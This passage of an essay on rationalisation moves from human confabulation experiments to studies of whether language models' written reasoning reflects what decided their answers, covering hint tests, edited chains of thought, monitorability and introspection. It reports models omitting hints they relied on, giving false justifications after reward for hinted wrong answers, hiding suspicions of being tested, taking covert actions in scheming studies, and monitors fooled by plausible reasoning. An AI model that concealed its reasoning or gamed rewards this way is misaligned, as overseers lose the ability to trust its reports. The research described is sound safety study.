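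A person who explains a swapped choice also spends longer looking at the face she rejected, and people tend to like what is familiar. To test whether familiarity explained the effect, the researchers ran a second experiment with 40 other people. Half had some choices swapped, as before. The other half held one photograph from each of six pairs for ten seconds, the chosen face in three pairs and the rejected face in the other three, and knew whether they had chosen it. They kept to their original choice 78 per cent of the time after holding the rejected face, while the first group did so 62 per cent of the time after a swap. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, but the comparison is weak because each group had only 20 people and the result was barely significant, even though the test treated each person's three choices as independent.

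These experiments can't show whether giving reasons changed people's later choices. Everyone who missed a swap believed they had chosen the substituted face and also explained why, and Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of the two. They didn't examine whether people who said more changed their choices more. They also tested everyone within a single session, and a 2014 study by another group found that a similar effect with faces had disappeared after a week.

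### Political views a week later

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked only some participants for reasons. They ran two experiments at Lund University in Sweden, with 140 and 232 people. Participants used a tablet to mark, on a line from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as free homework help for all elementary school students. The tablet then secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint.

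Each participant went over these two answers and two unaltered ones with the experimenter. Half of the participants only read out each answer and said whether it meant they agreed with the proposal. The other half also explained why they held that view. Participants in both groups could correct any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

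The researchers' combined estimates for the two experiments imply these average shifts towards the altered answer, in points out of 100:

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the altered answer, gave no reasons | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected it, gave no reasons | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it after being asked for reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |

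Many of these shifts took people to the other side of the issue. After a week, 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12 and 17 per cent.

People who accepted an altered answer moved about 20 points towards it without having to defend it, so believing they held a view was enough to change their later answers. Those who also gave reasons moved about 10 points further, and the researchers concluded that inventing reasons had increased the change.

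That conclusion is less secure than the table suggests, because being asked for reasons also affected who accepted the altered answers. People who had to give reasons corrected about 55 per cent of them, and people who didn't corrected about 45 per cent. Trying to defend an answer may have made people with firm views realise that it wasn't theirs, which would leave mostly people whose views were easier to change. Out of 100 altered answers, the group that gave no reasons would accept 55, for a total shift of 55 × 19.6 = 1,078 points. If ten of those 55 came from people who would have corrected them when asked for reasons, and who didn't shift at all, the other 45 must have shifted by 24 points on average. So selection could explain about 4 of the extra 10 points, and more only if some people moved away from the altered answer.

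The researchers decided at random who had to give reasons, so counting every altered answer, whether or not people corrected it, avoids this problem. By that measure, giving reasons added only about 3 points in each experiment. The difference could easily have been chance in the first experiment and fell just short of statistical significance in the second.

In the second experiment, participants spoke for between 36 and 255 seconds. Among those who accepted an altered answer, the time they took had almost no relation to how far their views later moved towards it. Among those who corrected it, slower participants did move further towards it. Strandberg and colleagues think many of these slower participants had begun to argue for the altered answer before they realised it was wrong. But people who were unsure of their view to begin with might also have taken longer to correct an answer and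 been easier to move.

### Ratings that spread without any change of mind

In the free-choice design, which dates from 1956, people rate a set of things, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item usually goes up and that of the rejected item goes down. Psychologists took this to show that choosing something makes people like it more, but in 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings can shift this way even if nobody's preferences change.

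Suppose Ella likes one print at 6 out of 10 and another at 5, and always will. Her ratings are noisy, so each comes out one point too low, exactly right or one point too high, with equal probability. The experimenter offers her these two prints because she has given them the same rating. She must have rated both 5 or both 6, which are equally likely, so her first rating of each print was 5.5 on average. She chooses the print she really prefers, then rates both again.

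| | Print she chooses | Print she rejects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much she likes it throughout | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| First rating, on average, when the two are equal | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Second rating, on average | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The gap grows from 0 to 1 although Ella hasn't changed her mind. Her choice only shows which print she liked more all along. Even if she picks the other print one time in five, the average gap is still 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Chen and Risen confirmed the problem by having some people rate paintings twice *before* choosing between them. Johansson and colleagues report that the ratings spread apart in this group too, though the choice couldn't have caused it.

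Experimenters can avoid the problem by controlling which item people think they chose. In the study of faces, a random swap decided whether each person received the left-hand or the right-hand photograph, so Johansson and colleagues could group people by the face they received rather than the one they picked. By the end, people who had received the left-hand face rated it 0.9 points above the right-hand one, while people who had received the right-hand face rated the left-hand one 0.1 points below it. Existing preferences can't explain this difference, because they didn't affect who received which face.

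In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues designed an experiment in which existing preferences could not affect the choice. Participants rated holiday destinations, and the researchers then asked them to choose between two that they were told would flash on a screen too briefly to see. The screen actually showed only meaningless symbols. Afterwards, the researchers told each person which destination they had supposedly chosen, and people rated it higher than before. In a follow-up study, some of these changes lasted up to three years. Participants didn't have to explain their choices, so this is further evidence that believing one chose something can be enough to make one like it more.

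Critics have objected that picking between two things people can't see is hardly a choice. The effects are also small. Four studies designed to answer Chen and Risen's objection produced an average difference of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 in the final ratings of the faces.

### Arguing for higher tuition fees

In another classic design, called induced compliance, people write an essay arguing for a position they reject. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour conflicts with their attitudes, and may change their attitudes to remove the conflict. People who had no choice about writing the essay can blame the experimenter, so those who think they wrote it freely should change their attitudes more. In the 1983 experiment that later researchers chose to repeat,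 the people who thought they had a choice did change more. The difference was very large, at 2.4 standard deviations, but each group had only ten people.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. At most of the laboratories, two groups of students had five minutes to write up to three arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenter reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. All three groups then rated the fee increase on a scale from 1 to 9.

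The students whom the experimenter had reminded felt freer to refuse, but their attitudes to the increase were no more favourable. They rated it 2.60 on average, compared with 2.66 among those who had simply been told to write. Both groups opposed the increase less than the students who had written about something else. The original study was designed to explain an effect of choice, but this much larger study did not find that effect.

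Some defenders of dissonance theory blame the procedure. According to *When Replication Fails*, a reply to the critics by Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones noted that even the students without a stated choice felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues answer that people had felt even freer in this condition in nine earlier studies, and that researchers had taken all nine as support for the theory. Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer while writing in favour of higher fees changed their attitudes more. But this may be because the students most opposed to higher fees felt least free and were also hardest to persuade.

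The critics also suggested that a short unrelated task before the essay had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people are nearly always doing something else first, so if that were enough to remove dissonance, people would seldom feel it in everyday life. They don't claim to have refuted the theory, but they question the earlier evidence for it. The median in 104 previous studies of this kind was 13.5 people per condition, but detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology would take about 86. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later commentary, looks for evidence outside the laboratory, in research on military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies.

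The difference between the two kinds of essay, which did hold up, is relevant to rationalisation because it suggests that giving reasons for a view can make people more favourable to it even when they know it isn't theirs. But the students might have been just as impressed by the same arguments if somebody else had written them. They also remained firmly opposed to the increase.

### Keeping the choice without the reason

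The experiments with faces and political views show that people often stand by a choice or opinion they wrongly believe was theirs, but not that they start to act on the reasons they gave for it. Someone who says she chose a woman for her earrings may choose the same woman again because she remembers choosing her. To find out whether she has adopted earrings as a reason, the researchers would have to show her new pairs in which only one woman wears them. Johansson and colleagues, and Strandberg and colleagues, tested people only on faces and proposals they had already judged.

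Even the lasting change in political answers may not reflect a change in what people think of the proposals. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people who accepted an altered answer later combined their memory of their original view with their memory of the false answer. Someone who first marked 80 and then saw her answer at 25 might settle on about 52, and the average shift after a few minutes roughly fit this explanation. Both research teams think people inferred their attitudes from what they believed they had done, as Daryl Bem proposed. Cushman's account requires the attitudes themselves to change, and we can't tell from survey answers whether they did.

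The manager's case also differs from these because she knows that she turned the man down and has invented only the reason. In the political experiments, the people most like her are those who explained answers they had really given. A few minutes later, they held those views no more strongly than people who had only confirmed their answers. They may have become attached to particular arguments without becoming more extreme, which the survey wouldn't have detected. They had also defended each answer only once, usually for a minute or two, whereas the man in Summers's example spent years telling people that he was a vegetarian for ethical reasons.

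## Whether a language model's written reasoning states what decided its answer

The manager gave her reason the day after she turned the man down, so it could influence only her later decisions. A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer and uses that text as input. If the firm's screening model writes "he has never managed a budget" and then "Reject", the sentence may have helped to produce the rejection, as Davidson required of a reason. It could still leave out the factor that most influenced the decision.

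### Notes on a whiteboard

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a language model to someone who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses her memory every ten seconds. Each time, she can read the board and add one word. She would probably use the board for intermediate results. She might do several sums in her head and write down only the last, or use abbreviations that nobody else understands. The board would then hold what she needed to carry on, but not everything she had done.

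A model is in a similar position because only the text carries information from one word to the next. In symbols,

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here S(k) is the text so far, including the user's question, M is the model's calculation of the next word, and ⊕ means adding that word to the end. Models also store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recalculate all of them from the text. Levy and colleagues call the text a "state", meaning it holds what the next step needs, whereas a log would record what the earlier steps did.

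Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which come up in counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program calculates each number by multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the products, so 42 is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. It needs the five earlier numbers to calculate 42, but the list of those numbers doesn't explain how it does so. Another program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtract ten from each number whenever it used one. It would be just as accurate, but its list would mislead anyone who assumed the written numbers were the ones it used in its calculations.

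This explains how a text could determine an answer without describing the calculation. It doesn't show that language models use private codes, and Levy and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary language may incline models to use words in their ordinary sense. They still state without qualification that the text is not a faithful explanation, but the experiments they cite show only that it sometimes isn't. An editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in autumn 2026 was more careful. According to a summary by the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, it said that readers can't assume the written steps match the process, and should treat a plausible explanation as a text to examine.

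### The hint test

To find out whether a chain of thought omits something that mattered, experimenters need to know one cause of the answer in advance. They can plant one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
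4. Count how often the chain of thought for those questions mentions the hint.

This applies the logic of the stocking study to single decisions. Some switches to the hinted option will still be accidents, because any extra sentence can change a few answers. Suppose an irrelevant sentence changes the answers to 60 of 1,000 four-option questions, and the new answers are spread evenly over the other three options. About 20 will land on the hinted option by chance. If 200 answers switch with the hint and 45 of the texts mention it, the measured rate is 22.5 per cent, but the rate among the 180 answers that the hint changed is 25 per cent. If a weak hint changed only 20 answers, half of the switches would be accidents, and the measured rate would be a much poorer estimate of how often the texts mention a hint that changed the answer.

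Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they placed worked examples before the question, and the right answer to every example was "A". This cue contained no false information, but it led GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to choose A more often. When cues favoured wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations of answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue. TecnoAndroid gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia in which Sydney is option A. A model might choose Sydney because of the pattern and then cite the city's fame as its reason.

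In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. It included two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Some hints were harmless, like the professor's opinion. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had unauthorised access to the system and giving it the answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* gives these rates:

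| How often the text mentioned a hint that changed the answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| Potentially harmful hints | 20% | 29% |

These models mentioned hints more often than older models without such training, but still omitted them most of the time. Further training increased how often they mentioned hints at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

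For Claude, the texts that left out the hint were also longer, averaging 2,064 tokens (words or word fragments) against 1,439 for those that mentioned it. Question difficulty may explain the difference, since the same study found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which presumably take longer to work through. The difference is therefore weak evidence for The Decoder's interpretation that models go to great lengths to obscure how they decided. An omission also can't show whether a model meant to deceive anyone.

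Newer models also leave things out of their written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons, and did not mention that this might be a test. But the output of an Anthropic tool that turns the model's internal numbers into English described the situation as one constructed to manipulate the model. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool detected such suspicions more than 5 per cent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model almost never wrote one down.

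This is less conclusive than a hint test, because the tool's descriptions are the output of a trained model and detecting a suspicion doesn't establish that it changed what Claude did. Other recent models often put such suspicions in writing. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported that OpenAI had looked for them in six models. Depending on the model, the suspicions appeared in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes OpenAI examined from real use of its coding tool, Codex.

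### Yes to both questions

A model might leave hints out of its reasoning only because experimenters have tampered with the question. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for a similar failure without hints. They asked models "Is X larger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y larger than X?" Unless the two are the same size, one answer should be yes and the other no. But models sometimes answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time.

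A model that doesn't know the answer will also contradict itself by guessing. So Arcuschin and colleagues asked the questions repeatedly and looked for a systematic leaning. The difference would look like this over 100 pairs of questions:

| | Yes to both | No to both | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses yes half the time | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Guesses yes 80% of the time | 64 | 4 | 32 |

A model that leans strongly towards answering yes might write that a river is 1,200 kilometres long when this supports a yes, and 1,000 kilometres long when the question is reversed. At least one of those figures is false, and neither argument mentions the leaning. Arcuschin and colleagues called this implicit post hoc rationalisation. They found it in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out long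 reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed to mention three-quarters of the hints it used, so a model can omit a great deal and still rarely contradict itself in this way.

Calling the model's argument "post hoc" assumes that the leaning had settled the answer before the model wrote the argument. The leaning may instead have affected which figure the model wrote, and the figure may then have settled the answer. The text would then have helped decide the answer, but it would still be a rationalisation in Ellis and Schwitzgebel's sense. In their example, Dana talks herself into keeping the newsagent's money before she keeps it.

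### Cutting the text short and changing it

Experimenters can also alter the written reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought off at different points and made the model answer immediately. In other tests, they inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there, reworded the text, or replaced it with dots.

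Cutting their written reasoning short often changed the models' answers to algebra problems but hardly ever changed their answers to easy science questions. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written, probably because they could reach more of the answers without it.

If half of a model's written reasoning can be removed without changing its answer, that half wasn't necessary for reaching the answer. It could still be true, because a model could work out an answer internally and then write an accurate account of how it did so. A changed answer is also hard to interpret, because the damaged text may simply have caused an error.

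*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a more exact test, for cases in which a fixed rule says what answer should follow from the intermediate text. Suppose the firm's model has to fill in a checklist of three requirements before its verdict, and the rule is to interview anyone who meets at least two. The experimenter first checks whether the verdict agrees with the model's own checklist. Then she changes an entry so that the rule gives the opposite verdict, and sees whether the model's verdict changes too. The two scores are

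F(ID) = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y]

F(strong) = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*]

N is the number of applications, m is the model's checklist and y is its verdict. The altered checklist is m*, and the verdict the model gives after it is y*. C is the rule, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the original verdict matches the original checklist for 9 of 10 applications, F(ID) is 0.9. If the new verdict also matches the altered checklist for only 4 of those 9, F(strong) is 0.4. In the other five cases, the model probably decided from the application itself rather than from its checklist.

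OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, also edited chains of thought while studying whether models would secretly pursue goals their developers didn't want. The Decoder reports that a model took covert actions more often when the researchers removed passages in which it suspected a test, and less often when they added such passages. A model that thinks it is being tested has a reason to behave well, so a reader would expect this effect if the words had their ordinary meaning, but would have no reason to expect it if they were a private code.

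### Leaving a cause out and making one up

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats an incomplete text as a false one. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt the model to think of facts that favour answer A, and those facts might then decide its answer. A text that listed the facts but left out the professor's opinion would report part of what happened.

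They first repeated the hint test with three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. The hint was a professor's suggested answer, a piece of code attached to the question that contained the answer, or black squares that marked it. In every combination, when a hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the texts omitted it. With the code and the squares, nearly all the texts omitted it.

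Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other measures to the texts that had failed.

- Filler Tokens, which comes from Lanham and colleagues, replaces the whole text with three dots. If the answer changes, the text counts as faithful.
- FUR, short for Faithfulness through Unlearning Reasoning Steps, adjusts the model's stored numbers until it has "unlearned" one written step. The model then answers without a chain of thought. If its answer has changed, the step counts as faithful, and a single such step is enough for the whole text to pass.

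More than 20 per cent of the texts passed the first test in many combinations, and 60 per cent passed it for one model with the black squares. At least half passed the second test for that model in every combination, and a larger model from the same family did about as well in most. The third model passed the first test more often and the second less often. Zaman and Srivastava report similar findings for larger models and reasoning models.

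These figures correct the hint test by showing that many of the texts were connected to how the model reached its answer. But neither measure checks whether a text correctly states what decided the answer. The professor's hint could lead a model to make up an argument for Sydney, which then makes the model more likely to answer Sydney. If replacing the argument with dots changed the answer to Canberra, Filler Tokens would count the invented argument as faithful. FUR can show that the model relied on information that also appears in the text, though it can be used only where the model gives the same answer with and without the text, and so didn't need the text to reach that answer.

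Their third measure, faithful@k, gives the model several attempts. For each question, they generated 128 responses and kept the n that switched to the hinted answer, of which c mentioned the hint. The measure is the chance that at least one of k responses, picked at random from the n, mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − (ways to pick k from the n − c that don't mention it) / (ways to pick k from all n)

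With the professor's hint, one model scored close to 0.9 when k was 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference with the code and the squares. Zaman and Srivastava take a rising score as a sign that the model had left things out for brevity, since a truly unfaithful text shouldn't improve with more attempts.

That inference is weaker than it looks. If 10 out of 100 texts mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84. The second score is higher only because 16 texts offer more chances to find a mention than one does. Someone who reads one text, as most users do, will see no mention of the hint nine times out of ten. If the manager admitted in one of ten accounts that the creased shirt had put her off, we would learn that she was able to say so, but we wouldn't conclude that she had left it out of the other nine just to be brief.

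The best support for their view comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of the hint's effect that goes through the text from the part that bypasses it. The experimenter can combine the question, with or without the hint, with a text written under either condition. Suppose the model then answers "Sydney" this often:

| | Text written without the hint | Text written with the hint |
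|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 5% | 65% |
| Question with the hint | 25% | 90% |

In this invented example, the hint raises the rate by 85 points in all. Swapping in the text alone raises it by 60 points, even though no hint is present and the text never mentions one. Adding the hint but keeping the old text raises it by only 20, and the other 5 points appear only when both change. Most of the hint's influence therefore goes through the written argument. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's influence could pass through texts that didn't mention it.

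So a high rate of omission isn't enough to show that a model makes up its reasons, but there is other evidence that models sometimes do. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. According to Exame, the models often gave false justifications for those answers instead of disclosing the shortcut. The Decoder reports that they disclosed it less than 2 per cent of the time.

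The rough test for the bank's explanations to Asha and Ben also works here. The experimenter can change the fact that a model cites, leave the hint alone, and see whether the answer changes. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether their answer would change if someone removed the hint.

### When the answer needs the text

A language model can't reach some answers without writing down intermediate steps. Almost all leading language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. Each layer can build on the results of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can perform before it writes the next word. Suppose a question gives a starting square on a large board and 500 moves, each of which depends on where the last one ended. If that is more steps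 than the layers can perform one after another, the model has to write down an intermediate position and continue from there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) states more generally that any long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the text somewhere.

For such tasks, the text has to contain information that the model uses, though not necessarily in a form that people can follow. William Merrill, a computer scientist who studies what transformers can compute, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." In the same article, Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that the usual way of training reasoning models gives them any incentive to write faithful texts.

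Models seem to find it harder to hide what they are doing when they need to write out their reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a task was difficult enough to require written reasoning, models struggled to keep a forbidden aim out of it without a lot of help. But naming Australia's capital or rejecting a one-page application doesn't take a long chain of steps, so the firm has little reason to assume that its screening model needed the paragraph about budgets to reach its verdict.

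The most capable models also have more control over what they write. In evaluations published in September 2026, researchers imposed constraints on the chain of thought. When the text ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed them in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TecnoAndroid reports that Astra could also describe an apparently unrelated everyday scene and still give the correct answer. Either Astra didn't need the text to work out the answer, or the description carried information that a reader wouldn't recognise.

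Well-written reasoning can also make a reader less careful. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions for violations. It missed 19 per cent of the records containing violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the full chain of thought. Exame points out that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation for the drop in detection, and that in other tests the chain of thought helped monitors catch problems they had missed when they saw only the actions.

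## Whether language models have inside knowledge of their own decisions

If someone asks the screening model why it answered "Reject", its explanation may or may not draw on how it reached that answer. To find out, researchers need to know something about the calculation that the explanation should describe.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One estimated the answer, and the other worked out its last digit. If the first route puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer has to be 95. But if someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

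Nisbett and Wilson thought their participants explained themselves in much this way, by applying a common theory to their own case. Anyone who has been to school could have given the same account without knowing anything about Claude. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. Nothing in that training would make the explanation match the method. (Anthropic's tools capture only a fraction of the calculation, so the model might also have carried the 1 somewhere the researchers couldn't see. Even then, its account would leave out the two routes they did find.)

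In another case, what Claude says about itself does depend on something inside it. By default, it says it doesn't have enough information to answer a question, but an internal signal that a name is familiar switches this default off. So it says which sport Michael Jordan played, but declines to answer about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers turned the signal on artificially, Claude consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The signal can also come on by itself when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, and Claude then makes something up. Whether it says "I don't know" seems to depend on how familiar the name is, which usually goes with knowing the answer but isn't the same thing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions a similar finding about people, who may seem to be examining their own memories when they are only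 judging by how familiar something feels.

### Reporting random preferences

Addition gives a model a ready-made wrong answer, because its training text is full of people explaining how to add. In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and two colleagues tested models on preferences that no common theory could predict. Morris had also led the study of people choosing between homes and films, and the design is similar:

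1. Invent 100 characters, each of whom chooses between things of one kind. Macbeth chooses between flats, and Thor between refrigerators.
2. Give each character random weights, from −100 to 100, for five attributes. Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.
3. Fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appear.
4. Have the model make new choices for each character, and estimate the weights it is actually using.
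5. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute.

The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. The table gives correlations.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the model used and the random weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights it reported and weights it used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
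| Reports by a model without fine-tuning and the weights the fine-tuned model used | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row shows the control, a model that was not trained on the characters' choices. Its reports contained almost no information about the weights, so the fine-tuned models' reports were not based on general knowledge of what people like. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because none of those choices appeared in the conversation.

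The researchers trained each model to report its weights by showing it the correct ones for half of the characters, then tested it on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had never trained into the models, so the models relied on their own ideas of what, say, Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. For these new characters, the training in reporting raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

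Some of that gain could come from the model understanding the question better. Suppose a model uses weights of 80, −60, 40, −20 and 10, where a minus sign means that it prefers less of something. If it reports 80, 60, 40, 20 and 10, it is exactly right about how much each attribute matters, but the correlation between the reported and actual weights is only 0.32. A few examples of correct reports could teach it to include the minus signs without giving it any more knowledge of itself.

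The trained models did nearly as well as the people who chose between homes, whose average correlation was 0.80. But the people had to report on nine attributes without training, though they had just made the choices and could remember some of them. More importantly, the paid observers in the human study had watched all the choices, whereas the models in the control had seen none. The control therefore rules out common knowledge as the explanation, but somebody who had studied Macbeth's 50 choices might have reported his weights just as well.

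*Self-Interpretability* also leaves open whether the models introspected. The fine-tuning that led them to use the weights may also have led them to report those weights. For instance, a model might have learned that Macbeth likes small flats, as it would learn a fact about anybody, and used that fact both to choose for him and to describe his preferences.

### Predicting its own answers

Felix Binder and colleagues had already compared a model with a well-informed observer in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and had it make the same predictions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's, which suggests that it used information its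 behaviour didn't reveal.

This is better evidence of privileged access than the random weights provide, but it is limited. A model can predict its answer by working it out and then reporting the feature it was asked about. Similarly, the manager could predict whether she would reject an applicant by imagining his application and noticing her verdict. She would know better than her colleague what she would decide, but might still have no idea why. Binder and colleagues also succeeded only with simple tasks.

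Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison without training the models to report on themselves, and found no such advantage. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, and it can also judge whether the sentence is grammatical. If a model had inside knowledge of its own grasp of grammar, its judgements should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow another model's, but they did not.

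In a second study, Song and colleagues looked at temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Song and colleagues found that the model was judging by the sentence's style, as any reader could. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was.

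### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model could detect a direct change to its internal state. As a model reads, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it while the model dealt with an unrelated request. He then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time.

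A success rate of one in five is low, but the model had thousands of concepts to choose from. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, notes that Anthropic's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials where Lindsey had planted nothing. Lindsey also required a report to depend on the internal state directly, not through text the model had already written. If a model writes about the sea and then says that someone has planted the idea of the sea, it may only be inferring this from its own text.

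Ferrara ran a larger set of tests on eight models that anyone can download, and found no such ability. He altered a model's internal calculations in some trials and left them alone in others, then asked the model whether anything had changed. His main measure was the chance that a model's response would point more strongly to a change in a randomly chosen altered trial than in a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the combined score was 0.5007.

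Yet the models did contain information about the alterations. In two of them, a simple classifier reading the same activations distinguished altered trials from unaltered ones with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. A model that Ferrara had access to, which had been specially trained to make such reports, made almost no mistakes. Another model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but expressed less confidence in it after an alteration. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap for a planted "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, its reports of the state exceeded those in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

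The speaking half of P.S.'s brain had no information about the snow, but Ferrara's models had the relevant information up to the last layer before they answered, and their answers still didn't include it. His results mean that finding information inside a model is no evidence that the model can report it. They don't refute Lindsey's results, because Ferrara's largest model had 15 billion parameters and is probably far smaller than Claude Opus 4.1.

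### Two conditions

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection has to meet two conditions:

- **Privileged access.** The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone.
- **Second-order computation.** The report must come from a representation *about* another internal state, and not simply from that state.

The second condition is harder to grasp. A model that sorts film reviews into good and bad uses its internal states to do so, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate without representing anything about the model's state.

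Singh and colleagues used the first condition to re-examine an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues. A model saw sentences about everyday conduct, each with a label that the original researchers had computed from the model's own activations, and then had to predict the labels of new sentences. It did well, which suggested inside knowledge, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well on one version of the task. On the other version, Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels used to set up the task, so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model then did little better than always giving the most common label.

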